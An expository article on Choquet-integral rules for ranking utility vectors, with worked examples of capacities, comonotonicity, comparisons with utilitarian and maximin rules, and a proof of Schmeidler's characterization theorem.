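# Choquet-integral rules for ranking utility vectors in bargaining and social welfare

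## Utility vectors, capacities and the Choquet integral

A Choquet rule chooses among outcomes that affect several people. It describes each outcome by a list of utilities, one per person, turns each list into a single score, and picks the feasible list or lists with the highest score. It works like a weighted average, except that it gives a weight to every group of people and not just to each person, so two people together can count for more or less than the sum of their separate weights.

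Economists use the method in welfare economics to judge how good a distribution of well-being is, and in bargaining theory to study what agreement a group should reach. Ok and Zhou (1997) named the bargaining version in *The Choquet Bargaining Solutions* and worked out exactly which bargaining rules belong to the family.

### Choosing from a feasible set

Nakamura (2025), in *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*, describes two people, Ann and Bob, who divide a fixed amount of capital and use it to produce goods for themselves. Ann is much more productive than Bob. As an invented example, suppose they have ten units of capital, and each unit yields 2 units of utility if Ann uses it and 1 if Bob does. If Ann takes everything, she gets 20 and Bob gets 0, written (20, 0). If Bob takes everything, the result is (0, 10), and an even split gives (10, 5). These lists are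 utility vectors, and Ann and Bob will end up with one of the many they can reach. For n people, a utility vector has the form (x1, ..., xn), with one number for each person.

A social welfare function assigns each utility vector a number, with higher numbers for better vectors. A choice rule picks one or more vectors from each feasible set, usually those that maximise a social welfare function. It must be able to pick several because vectors can tie for the maximum. If the function is the sum of utilities, Ann gets all the capital. If it is the utility of the worse-off person, Ann gets a third of the capital and both people have a utility of about 6.7.

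A Choquet rule gives each utility vector a score that depends only on that vector. This makes it simpler than some choice rules that do not come from a social welfare function. For example, a rule might give people shares in proportion to the most that each could have got from the feasible set. Its choice between two vectors can then change when a third becomes available, so no fixed ranking of vectors explains its choices.

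A bargaining problem consists of the set of utility vectors that a group can reach by agreement and the disagreement point, which is the utility vector that results if the group fails to agree. This format goes back to John Nash's 1950 paper. As *Rational Bargaining* (2026) points out, it starts from people's utilities and leaves out the alternatives that produce them. A dispute about land and a dispute about wages therefore count as the same problem if they have the same attainable utility vectors and the same disagreement point.

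Theorists usually set the disagreement point to zero, so that every number measures a gain from agreement. After this shift, the person with the lowest number is the one who gains least, who may well be the richest person in the negotiation.

Nakamura requires the feasible set to be closed and bounded, everyone to be able to gain something, and people to be able to throw utility away, so that if (10, 5) is feasible, (10, 4) is too. Many authors also require the set to be convex, meaning that any point on the straight line between two feasible vectors is feasible. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) gives the standard justification, that people can randomise. If the capital were a single machine that only one person could own, a fair coin would still give Ann and Bob expected utilities of (10, 5). This justification does not hold where lotteries are impossible or forbidden,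 so the paper also allows non-convex sets.

All of this assumes that different people's utilities are on a common scale, so that "Ann is better off than Bob" (a comparison of levels) and "Ann would gain more than Bob would lose" (a comparison of gains) can be true or false. A Choquet rule needs both kinds of comparison because it first sorts people by level and then adds up differences. Nakamura, whose rules also need both, states the assumption without discussing it further. Many economists would want it defended, and much of the disagreement over Nash's own solution concerns this assumption.

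### Capacities

The weights on groups come from a capacity, a function v that gives each group of people a number. The empty group gets 0, the group of everyone gets 1, and a group never gets less than any group it contains. The last condition is called monotonicity. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, interprets it to mean that adding a member to a combination cannot make the combination less important.

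Here is a capacity for three people, with v(12) short for the number that goes to persons 1 and 2 together:

v(1) = 0.2, v(2) = 0.2, v(3) = 0.3

v(12) = 0.6, v(13) = 0.5, v(23) = 0.5

v(123) = 1

The capacity is monotone, because each pair's number is at least as large as either member's and no larger than 1. A pair's number need not equal the sum of its members' numbers. It does for persons 1 and 3 (0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5) and for persons 2 and 3, but persons 1 and 2 have 0.6 together and only 0.2 each. Marichal calls such a surplus synergy, and the opposite case, where the pair has less than the sum, redundancy. A capacity is additive if every group's number equals the sum of its members' numbers, and the Choquet integral is then an ordinary weighted sum.

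A simple utility vector shows what a capacity value such as v(12) = 0.6 means. If persons 1 and 2 each have a utility of 1 and person 3 has 0, the Choquet integral of the vector (1, 1, 0) is v(12), or 0.6. The integral of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) is also 0.6, so an evaluator with this capacity thinks that a full unit for persons 1 and 2, with nothing for person 3, is exactly as good as 0.6 for everybody. Schmeidler (1986), in *Integral representation without additivity*, recovers the capacity in this way, by evaluating vectors of ones and zeros. This makes the numbers easier to interpret, because each is the answer to a question one could ask a person.

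To specify a capacity, the evaluator must choose a number for every group other than nobody and everybody. That means six numbers for three people and 1,022 for ten. A weighted sum for ten people needs only nine, because the weights sum to 1. In practice, anyone who uses a capacity for more than a handful of people has to impose some pattern on its values.

### The integral in two forms

A bar chart can represent a utility vector with one bar per person, ordered from shortest to tallest, where each bar's height is that person's utility. We can add up the area bar by bar or in horizontal layers. Barnett and Ding, in *Expected Utility Maximization Under Weakened Assumptions Consistent with Behavioral Economics*, use this picture to introduce the Choquet integral, which adds up the horizontal layers, with each layer's width equal to the capacity of the group of people whose bars reach it.

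To write this down, let s1, s2, ..., sn be the utilities sorted from lowest to highest. Let G1 be the group of everyone, G2 the group of everyone except the worst-off person, and so on up to Gn, which contains only the best-off person. The layer form of the Choquet integral is

C(x) = s1·v(G1) + (s2 − s1)·v(G2) + ... + (sn − sn−1)·v(Gn).

Everyone has at least s1, so the first layer counts in full. Everyone except the worst-off person has a further s2 − s1, and this layer is weighted by v(G2). Only the best-off person has the top layer, which is weighted by the value v assigns to that person alone.

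Now take the vector (6, 2, 4) and the capacity above. Person 2 is worst off with 2, person 3 is next with 4, and person 1 has 6. The first layer has height 2 and reaches everyone. The second runs from 2 to 4 and reaches persons 1 and 3, whose capacity is 0.5. The third runs from 4 to 6 and reaches only person 1, with capacity 0.2. The score is

2 + 2(0.5) + 2(0.2) = 3.4.

Swap the utilities of persons 2 and 3, so that the vector becomes (6, 4, 2). The bottom and top layers stay as they were. The middle layer now reaches persons 1 and 2, whose capacity is 0.6, and the score is

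2 + 2(0.6) + 2(0.2) = 3.6.

The two vectors have different scores because the same three utilities go to different people. Both vectors have a mean of 4 and a minimum of 2, so neither measure distinguishes them.

This difference can change the ranking. The equal vector (3.5, 3.5, 3.5) scores 3.5, because all of it lies in the first layer. The Choquet rule therefore ranks it above (6, 2, 4) but below (6, 4, 2). Both unequal vectors have a larger total, 12 against 10.5, but leave the worst-off person with less.

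The weight form goes bar by bar instead:

C(x) = s1·[v(G1) − v(G2)] + s2·[v(G2) − v(G3)] + ... + sn·v(Gn).

The two forms are the same sum with the terms grouped differently. In the layer form, s1 is multiplied by v(G1) in the first layer and by −v(G2) in the second, which together give s1·[v(G1) − v(G2)]. Similarly, s2 is multiplied by v(G2) and then by −v(G3), and so on up the list. Only sn occurs once, because there is no layer above it.

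For (6, 2, 4), the weight form gives person 2 a weight of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, person 3 a weight of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and person 1 a weight of 0.2. The score is 2(0.5) + 4(0.3) + 6(0.2) = 1 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 3.4, as before. For (6, 4, 2), the weights are 0.4 for person 3, 0.4 for person 2 and 0.2 for person 1, and the score is 0.8 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 3.6.

Written this way, the integral is a weighted average for any one vector. Monotonicity guarantees that no weight is negative. The weights add up to 1 because every capacity added in one weight is subtracted in another, except v(G1), which is 1. The score therefore never falls below the lowest utility or rises above the highest. It also follows that adding the same amount to everyone's utility adds that amount to the score, and doubling everyone's utility doubles the score. Marichal lists these properties along with continuity, which ensures that the score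 reaches a maximum on any closed and bounded feasible set, so the Choquet rule always selects at least one vector from such a set.

### Each ordering has its own weights

Each person's weight depends on how the people are ranked by utility. It is the amount by which adding that person raises the capacity of the group of people who are better off. Person 1's weight is v(1) = 0.2 when nobody is better off, v(12) − v(2) = 0.4 when only person 2 is, v(13) − v(3) = 0.2 when only person 3 is, and 1 − v(23) = 0.5 when both are.

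Three people can stand in six orders. If the utilities to hand out are always 2, 4 and 6, the six cases are these:

| From worst off to best off | Utility vector | Weights on persons 1, 2, 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 | (6, 2, 4) | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | (6, 4, 2) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | (2, 6, 4) | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | (4, 6, 2) | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 3.6 |
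| 1, 2, 3 | (2, 4, 6) | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 3.6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | (4, 2, 6) | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 3.6 |

If all six vectors were feasible and nothing else was, the Choquet rule would pick the four that score 3.6.

The table has only four different sets of weights, because two of them appear twice. When person 1 is worst off, the weights are the same whichever of persons 2 and 3 is ahead, because the capacity of that pair is the sum of their individual capacities. The same is true of persons 1 and 3 when person 2 is worst off. Swapping the two better-off people changes the weights only when they are persons 1 and 2, who have a surplus as a pair. If every pair had a surplus or a deficit, such a swap would change the weights no matter who was worst off.

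If two people have the same utility, listing them in either order gives the same integral, because the layer between them has zero height and its capacity is multiplied by zero. As Ozbek (2026) describes in *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, the space of utility vectors divides into regions, one for each ordering of the people. The integral is linear within each region, meaning it is an ordinary weighted sum, and neighbouring regions overlap exactly where there are ties.

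Two vectors x and y are comonotonic if they lie in a common region. Equivalently, no two people are ranked one way in x and the opposite way in y, which means that (xi − xj)(yi − yj) ≥ 0 for every pair of people i and j. The vectors (6, 2, 4) and (9, 1, 5) are comonotonic because in both, person 1 is ahead of person 3, who is ahead of person 2. The vectors (6, 2, 4) and (6, 4, 2) are not, because persons 2 and 3 change places, and for that pair the product is (2 − 4)(4 − 2) = −4.

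Comonotonicity is not transitive, because a tie between two people is compatible with either ranking of them. For example, (6, 4, 4) is comonotonic with both (6, 2, 4) and (6, 4, 2), but those two vectors are not comonotonic with each other. A vector that gives everyone the same utility is comonotonic with every vector.

Comonotonic vectors and their sum share a set of weights, so the score of the sum is the sum of the scores. Schmeidler proved that Choquet integrals are the only rules that have this property and meet certain mild conditions.

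### From uncertain outcomes to people

The French mathematician Gustave Choquet wrote his "Theory of capacities", published in the *Annales de l'Institut Fourier* for 1953/54, about potential theory, the mathematics behind gravitational and electric fields. In *不確実下の非線形効用関数としての Choquet-Stieltjes 積分*, a Japanese paper on the integral as a utility function under uncertainty, Narukawa and Torra credit Schmeidler and a group around Murofushi with later treating Choquet's construction as an integral for non-additive functions in general.

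Schmeidler wanted the Choquet integral for decisions in which nobody knows the probabilities. Barnett and Ding work through the standard example, Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is a colour named in the bet. Someone who dislikes uncertainty prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No probabilities can produce both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires black to be more likely than red.

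A capacity can produce these preferences. Barnett and Ding assign 1/3 to red, 1/6 each to black and yellow, 2/3 to "black or yellow", and 1/2 to each of the other two pairs. If utility is just money, the bet on red then scores 33.3 and the bet on black 16.7, while "black or yellow" scores 66.7 and "red or yellow" 50. The separate values for black and yellow add up to 1/3, half the 2/3 assigned to the pair. This shortfall reflects that the person knows the total for black and yellow but not how it is split.

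The same arithmetic works if red, black and yellow are people instead of colours. In the theory of uncertainty, the entries of a vector are what one person gets in different states of the world, and the capacity measures how much the person will stake on a set of states. If people replace the states, the entries become what different people get in one state of the world, and the person choosing a bet becomes an evaluator of distributions. Gajdos (2002) applies the integral this way in *Measuring Inequalities without Linearity in Envy*, with incomes as the entries. Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler do the same in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, where they note that much of the work on inequality already used measures that are linear as long as the social ranking of individuals stays the same. The Gini index and the income of the poorest person are two such measures.

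Researchers on inequality and risk shared ideas before they used the Choquet integral to do so. Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, date this exchange to September 1970, when one issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* carried Atkinson's article on inequality and Rothschild and Stiglitz's on risk. They observe that the criteria in the two articles are equivalent apart from their economic interpretations. For inequality, a social planner takes the gambler's place and uses one utility function for everybody. This function is a common measure of well-being and need not be any actual person's.

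Because choice under uncertainty and social welfare are formally equivalent here, theorems about one also apply to the other, but the reasons for using a non-additive capacity do not. Only one state of the world occurs, whereas all the people exist together, and a loss to one of them is a real loss whatever the others get. The gambler used a non-additive capacity because he did not know what was in the urn. A planner who knows exactly what everyone will get needs another reason, such as a dislike of inequality or a concern for particular groups.

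Using one fixed capacity also means that groups keep the same weights in a poor society as in a rich one. A planner who uses it cannot reflect the view that inequality matters more among the destitute than among the comfortable, unless the utility numbers already allow for it. Ozbek studies a similar assumption for gamblers, whose capacity may change with how well off they are overall. In Ozbek's model, the capacity stays fixed only if adding the same utility to every state always raises the value of a gamble by that amount. Ozbek cites experiments by Baillon and Placido in which aversion to ambiguity tended to fall as people became better off, but these concern individual gamblers and do not show how planners ought to weight groups.

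Treating person 2 differently from person 3 also needs more justification than treating one state differently from another. Red and black, for instance, are different events about which one knows different things. Gajdos thinks it reasonable to require that the capacity be symmetric, meaning that it depends only on the size of a group, and interprets this requirement as impartiality, but grants that it is "not indisputable". The capacity in the three-person example is not symmetric, because it assigns 0.6 to persons 1 and 2 together but 0.5 to persons 1 and 3. That gap of 0.1, multiplied by the two units of utility in the middle layer, accounts for the whole difference between 3.6 and 3.4.

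## Weighted sums and maximin: the two classical positions

Weighted sums and maximin are much older rules that need no separate judgement about pairs or larger groups. A weighted sum multiplies each person's utility by a fixed weight and adds the results. Maximin ranks utility vectors by the utility of the worst-off person. Each is a Choquet rule with a particular capacity.

An additive capacity gives the weighted sum. If wi is the capacity of person i alone, adding person i to any better-off group raises that group's capacity by wi. Person i therefore has weight wi in every ordering, and the score is always w1x1 + ... + wnxn.

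The Choquet integral reduces to maximin when the capacity is 1 for the whole group and 0 for every smaller group. The layers above the first then add nothing, so the score is s1, the lowest utility.

### The case for adding utilities

Utilitarians judge outcomes by total well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took for granted that well-being should be added up. They credit the economist John Harsanyi with finally giving compelling arguments for it.

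The best known of these, from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, concerns lotteries, in which each possible outcome has a known probability. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, give a version with three main premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
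- Society also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Society therefore ranks lotteries by a weighted sum w1U1 + ... + wnUn, where Ui is person i's expected utility and the weights w1, ..., wn are fixed.

In the proof, the third premise implies that the social value of a lottery depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values under the two, and by the second premise the social value is halfway too. The same reasoning applies to any other odds. A function that treats every mixture this way is a weighted sum plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the ranking.

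The coin toss also shows why the sum ignores distribution. Suppose (6, 2) and (2, 6) are socially equally good. A fair coin toss between them gives each person an expected utility of 4, and its social value must lie halfway between theirs, which makes it equal to both. So (4, 4) is no better than (6, 2). Anyone who thinks (4, 4) is better has to reject a premise. Peter Diamond rejected the second premise in a well-known objection of 1967.

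The premises of Harsanyi's theorem allow zero or even negative weights. The weights are positive if society must also approve of any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, and if for each person there are two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not. Equal weights need a further assumption of impartiality. The theorem also doesn't show that expected-utility numbers measure how well off people are, since an increasing but nonlinear rescaling of them would represent the same preferences. Harsanyi's defenders have to argue separately that the numbers measure well-being.

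Another argument for adding does not depend on risk. Suppose a decision gives persons 1 and 2 either (4, 4) or (6, 3), and person 3 gets the same either way. The sum favours (6, 3) whatever person 3 has. Maximin favours (4, 4) if person 3 has 10, because 4 is more than 3, but the options tie if person 3 has 2, because the minimum is then 2 in both cases. Person 3 has no stake in the decision, so it seems odd that person 3's utility should affect it. Separability is the requirement that it should not. D'Aspremont and Gevers argue that separability is also practical, because a planner who accepts it can be vague about who exactly belongs to society, as long as everyone with something at stake is included.

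A stronger form of the same idea requires that adding an amount to one person's utility in both options never changes their ranking, even if the amounts differ from person to person. D'Aspremont and Gevers derive the unweighted sum from this requirement and two mild axioms, that names do not matter and that a vector is better if everyone has more, using an argument by John Milnor. For example, (6, 2, 4) and (3, 4, 5) both add up to 12. Since names do not matter, (6, 2, 4) is as good as (2, 4, 6). Subtracting 2 from the first person, 4 from the second and 5 from the third in both (2, 4, 6) and (3, 4, 5) leaves (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). These are the same once sorted, so the original vectors are equally good. If one vector has a larger total, taking the same amount from everyone in it until the totals match gives a reduced vector that ties with the other one. Everyone has more in the original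 than in the reduced vector, so the vector with the larger total is better.

The subtraction step is not valid under a non-additive Choquet rule, because taking different amounts from different people can change who is worst off, and therefore the weights.

The standard complaint against the sum is that it ignores distribution. Utilitarians reply that it ignores only the distribution of utility. If two people divide 100 units of income and each has a utility equal to the square root of their income, an even split gives a total utility of about 14.1, while giving everything to one of them gives 10. The faster the value of extra income falls, the more the sum favours equal incomes. Harsanyi went further and suggested that aversion to inequality and aversion to risk are the same attitude, which people's utilities already reflect.

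This reply is a good one for income among similar people, but it doesn't help Bob, who gets no capital when the sum is maximized because Ann is more productive. If Bob is less productive because of a disability, many people would say that he should get more than Ann.

### Rawls's difference principle

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) sets out the difference principle, which requires society to arrange social and economic inequalities "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". Rawls ranked this principle below equal liberty and equal opportunity, so it applies only once a society has secured both.

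Economists usually state Rawls's principle as maximin over utilities, but he applied it to primary goods, which are things useful to people whatever else they want, such as income and wealth. The two versions can disagree. Someone with a high income and very expensive tastes may have the lowest utility in society and would then come first under maximin over utilities, whereas Rawls held people responsible for their own tastes. Amartya Sen criticised the use of primary goods because people with disabilities may need more of them to do the same things. Rawls also had no precise way to combine several primary goods into one index. Mongin and Pivato (2021) recount in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation* that he later allowed income or wealth to stand in for the whole list.

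Rawls defended the principle in two ways. The direct defence starts from the claim that the distribution of natural talents is a collective asset. On this view, talented people may profit from their luck only on terms that also help those who were less lucky. If the worst-off would do better under another arrangement, even large losses to others do not justify denying it to them.

In the more famous defence of maximin, people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. Rawls thought they would pick the society whose worst position is best. Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality* that they would maximise expected utility instead. He added that maximin would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone fortunate in any way, including people who merely have good health. His examples included doctors allocating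 scarce treatment between patients with different prospects.

*Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls 1974) had already called maximin for distribution and maximin for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and gave reasons for the first that did not depend on the second. Harsanyi's point about extreme caution therefore does not refute those reasons. His medical examples are harder to dismiss. Rawls answered that the principle was meant for the basic structure of society, not for small-scale cases, but Mongin and Pivato think this dismisses the examples too quickly, because a small case can represent a choice between types of society.

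### Many small gains against one large loss

Maximin lets a tiny loss to the worst-off person outweigh enormous gains to everyone else. It ranks (3, 3, 3) above (100, 100, 2.9), and would still do so if a million people, rather than two, were at 100. Few people accept this when they see it in numbers. The best defence of maximin is that the obvious alternatives also have consequences that few people accept.

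Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, quotes an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in a television transmitter room, and he is getting very painful electric shocks. Freeing him would take the station off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. Ranking the options by their sum of utilities favors waiting if the audience is large enough.

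This judgement is much milder than maximin, since Jones has a lot to lose and each viewer very little, but it is surprisingly hard to accept it without accepting maximin too. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, assume that tiny gains to the well-off, however many people receive them, never justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. They add replication invariance, which requires the ranking of two vectors to stay the same when the whole population is copied any number of times. Together with two standard axioms, that gains for everyone are good and that equalising transfers do no harm, these assumptions lead to maximin, which gives the worst-off person priority even when that person gains very little and others lose a lot.

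Sakamoto finds a conflict that does not need replication invariance. Here is his proof with invented numbers. Suppose we accept two principles:

- It is worth giving one very poor person 10 units even if any number of rich people lose 1 each.
- It is worth taking 1 unit from one person if at least three others gain 2 each.

Suppose there are 3 very poor people and 99 rich ones. Applying the first principle once for each poor person gives each of them 10 units and takes 3 from each rich person. We then apply the second principle eleven times to each poor person, or 33 times in all, with a different three rich people gaining each time. Each poor person loses 11 units and each rich person gains 2. Everyone ends up 1 unit below where they started, although we approved of every step.

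The sum avoids this contradiction by rejecting the first principle, and maximin by rejecting the second. Sakamoto instead requires that the gainers make up a large enough share of the population. If the share is one half, 51 people must gain each time. After 33 rounds each rich person can have gained 17 times, which leaves the rich 31 units better off and removes the contradiction. But Sakamoto shows that if equalising transfers count as harmless, this pair of principles is still incompatible with replication invariance. Replication invariance must then be given up, so what is right for a village may be wrong for a country made up of a thousand identical villages.

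This may not be a serious drawback. If the number of people matters at all, a thousand copies of a problem might be a different problem. But the dispute exposes a gap in any Choquet rule. Its capacity is defined for one fixed population, so someone who wants to use the rule for both villages and countries must also decide how the capacity changes as people are added.

### A blend of the mean and the minimum

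The simplest compromise uses a number r between 0 and 1. Let v(S) = (1 − r)|S|/n for every group S short of everyone, where |S| is the number of people in the group, and let v be 1 for everyone. This capacity is (1 − r) times the equal-weight additive capacity plus r times the maximin capacity. The integral multiplies each layer by its capacity and adds, so the score splits in the same way:

C(x) = (1 − r) × mean + r × minimum.

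The vector (6, 2, 4) has a mean of 4 and a minimum of 2, so it scores 4 − 2r. The vector (3, 3, 3) scores 3 for every r.

| r | Score of (6, 2, 4) | Score of (3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranking switches at r = 1/2. There, the worst-off of the three people has a weight of 2/3 and the others have 1/6 each, so one unit of utility for the worst-off counts as much as four units for anyone else. With a thousand people and the same r, it counts as much as 1,001 units.

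*An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings* (Bossert and Kamaga, 2018) identifies axioms, including continuity and two transfer principles, under which a ranking depends only on the mean and the minimum utility. The blend of the two then follows if the ranking stays the same when everyone's unit or zero point of utility changes together. *The utilitarian–maximin social welfare function and anomalies in social choice* (Schneider and Kim, 2020) gives another derivation and argues that the blend explains some experimental choices that conflict with standard theory.

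The three rules compare as follows:

| Requirement | Equal-weight sum | Maximin | Blend, 0 < r < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes in utility never make the ranking jump (continuity) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names do not matter (anonymity) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A gain for one person with no loss to others is an improvement (strong Pareto) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unaffected people have no influence (separability) | Yes | No | No |
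| Raising a worse-off person towards a better-off one is never bad, whatever the better-off one loses (Hammond equity) | No | Yes | No |

The sum violates Hammond equity, while maximin violates strong Pareto and separability. Maximin fails strong Pareto because it ranks (2, 4, 6) and (2, 4, 60) as equally good.

A defender of maximin can recover both by moving to leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. But leximin is not continuous. It ranks (1 + ε, 1 + ε) above (1, 5) for every ε > 0, yet it ranks (1, 1) below (1, 5). A Choquet integral is continuous, so no capacity can reproduce leximin.

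The blend can violate separability more severely than maximin does. In the earlier choice between (4, 4) and (6, 3) for persons 1 and 2, the blend with r = 1/2 favors the first option by 5 to about 4.7 if person 3 has 10, but the ranking reverses if person 3 has 2, with the second option ahead by about 2.8 to 2.7. Under maximin, the same change in person 3's utility only turned a preference into a tie.

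A theorem by Deschamps and Gevers, which d'Aspremont and Gevers report, implies that for three or more people a Choquet rule that satisfies strong Pareto is separable only if it is a weighted sum. Any other such rule lets people with nothing at stake affect some decisions, and anyone who wants to use one has to explain why they should. The natural explanation is that these people affect who counts as badly off, and that this matters.

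The blend also handles the Jones case badly. Suppose one person is far below everyone else and would gain 10 from a rescue. With r = 1/2, no number of better-off people losing 1 each can outweigh that, because the rise in the minimum adds 5 to the blend and their losses subtract at most 0.5. Now suppose two people are trapped and equally badly off, and we can rescue only one. The minimum doesn't change, so the gain counts only through the mean, and eleven people losing 1 each outweigh it. This happens at every r below 1. The result is odd, because a second victim shouldn't make the first one's pain less important.

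### Between Rawls and Harsanyi

Mongin and Pivato think that both sides of the original debate drew the contrast too sharply, and call the exchange "fairly crude in retrospect". They propose a min-over-weights rule, which scores a distribution by its lowest weighted average over a set of weightings of individuals. If the set contains every possible weighting, the lowest average puts all the weight on the worst-off person and the rule is maximin. If the set contains only one weighting, the rule is a weighted sum. They prove that a larger set gives a more egalitarian rule, so there is a continuum between the two positions. They apply the rule to resources such as income rather than to utilities, which keeps it closer to Rawls than most economists' versions. They also object that both sides overlooked uncertainty about how much a society will have available to distribute.

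In one of their examples, each of two people must have a weight between 1/3 and 2/3. The distribution (6, 2) then scores 2(2/3) + 6(1/3), or about 3.3, the same as under the blend with r = 1/3. In general, the blend is the lowest weighted average over all weightings that give everyone at least (1 − r)/n.

Mongin and Pivato present their rules as a reconstruction of the difference principle. They do show that respectable axioms can support moving part of the way from Harsanyi's position towards Rawls's. But a Rawlsian might not recognise the result as the difference principle. With weights between 1/3 and 2/3, the poorer person can lose one unit as long as the richer one gains more than two, and Rawls meant his direct defence to rule out that kind of compensation.

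## Why only rank-preserving gains should add up

When two utility vectors rank people in the same order, weighted sums, maximin and the blend of the mean and the minimum all give the sum of the vectors a score equal to the sum of their scores. Under maximin, for example, (6, 2, 4) scores 2 and (9, 1, 5) scores 1. Person 2 is worst off in both, and therefore also in their sum, (15, 3, 9), which scores 3.

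This property is called comonotonic additivity. Schmeidler proved in 1986 that the Choquet integrals are the only rules that satisfy both it and a mild regularity condition. Anyone who objects to Choquet rules in general must therefore reject one of these conditions, and most of the argument is about comonotonic additivity.

### Gains that offset each other

With two people and the capacity v(1) = v(2) = 0.3, the score is the lower utility plus 0.3 times the gap between the two utilities. The vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) score 1.2 each, but their sum, (4, 4), scores 4, which is 1.6 more than their combined scores. Each vector is unequal, but they favor different people, so the inequalities cancel when the vectors are added.

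Adding (2, 1) to (4, 0) instead gives (6, 1), which scores 1 + 5(0.3) = 2.5. This equals the sum of the separate scores, 1.2 for (4, 0) and 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 for (2, 1). The scores add because person 1 is ahead in both vectors, so neither gap offsets the other.

We can also write this rule as the mean minus 0.2 times the gap. Means always add up, but gaps do so only if the same person is ahead both times. In the first case, different people are ahead, so the two gaps of 4 cancel. The rule then no longer subtracts 0.2 × 8, which accounts for the extra 1.6. In the second case, the same person is ahead, so the gaps of 4 and 1 add up to 5.

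The idea comes from hedging. Principi, Wakker and Wang (2025), in *Anticomonotonicity for preference axioms*, explain that comonotonic bets give the least opportunity to hedge, because they do well and badly in the same circumstances. Someone who dislikes uncertainty may value two bets more together than separately if one pays when the other doesn't, but has no reason to if they pay at the same time. Among people, the counterpart of a hedge is a gain that goes to whoever is behind. The comparison is imperfect because a hedge protects the person who holds it, while person 2's gain does nothing for person 1. The gain only makes them more equal, which adds value only for an evaluator who cares about equality.

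Comonotonic additivity does not itself require such an evaluator. With v(1) = v(2) = 0.7, the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) each score 2.8, but their sum scores only 4. Offsetting never lowers the total if the capacity is convex, meaning that adding a person to a group raises its capacity at least as much as adding that person to a smaller group inside it.

### The theorem and its proof

Let H be any function that gives each utility vector a score. Miranda, Grabisch and Gil (2018), in *Axiomatic structure of k-additive capacities*, state the theorem with three conditions:

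- The vector (1, ..., 1) scores 1.
- If nobody has less in x than in y, then H(x) is at least H(y). This is monotonicity.
- If x and y are comonotonic, then H(x + y) = H(x) + H(y).

H is then the Choquet integral for the capacity v(S) = H(1S), where 1S is the vector that gives 1 to every member of the group S and 0 to everyone else. Any score that meets the conditions therefore has weights on groups, even though such weights are not part of the conditions.

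For finitely many people, the proof is short and starts with scaling. Every vector is comonotonic with itself, so H(2x) = H(x) + H(x) = 2H(x), and likewise H(3x) = 3H(x). Since x is the sum of three copies of x/3, H(x/3) = H(x)/3. The same reasoning gives H(qx) = qH(x) for every positive rational number q.

Monotonicity extends this to numbers that are not fractions, such as √2. If no utility in x is negative, √2·x lies between 1.41x and 1.42x, so its score lies between 1.41H(x) and 1.42H(x). Closer fractions narrow the range until only √2·H(x) is left. If some utilities are negative, we first add the same constant to everyone's utility to make them all positive. This constant vector is comonotonic with every vector, so we can subtract its score afterwards. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number therefore multiplies the score by that number, a property called positive homogeneity.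 It follows that (t, ..., t) scores t. This also holds for negative t, because (t, ..., t) and (−t, ..., −t) add up to the zero vector, which scores 0.

The next step cuts the vector into layers. For (6, 2, 4),

(6, 2, 4) = 2(1, 1, 1) + 2(1, 0, 1) + 2(1, 0, 0).

The groups that receive something are everyone, then persons 1 and 3, then person 1. Each group lies inside the one before, so no layer puts anyone ahead of a person who is ahead in another layer. The layers are therefore comonotonic, and so are the sum of the first two and the third. Applying additivity twice and then homogeneity gives

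H(6, 2, 4) = 2H(1, 1, 1) + 2H(1, 0, 1) + 2H(1, 0, 0) = 2 + 2v(13) + 2v(1).

With v(13) = 0.5 and v(1) = 0.2, this equals 3.4, as the layer form gave before. The same cut turns the score of any vector into the layer form. The function v is a capacity because the zero vector scores 0, the vector of ones scores 1, and, by monotonicity, a group's value is at least that of any group inside it.

Conversely, every Choquet integral meets the three conditions. Everyone together has capacity 1, so the vector of ones scores 1. Comonotonic vectors share a set of weights, so their scores add up. For monotonicity, suppose nobody has less in x than in y. The two vectors may still rank people differently and so have different weights. But at any height in the bar chart, the group whose bars reach that height in x contains the group whose bars reach it in y, so its capacity is at least as large. The integral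 adds up these capacities over all heights, so x scores at least as much as y.

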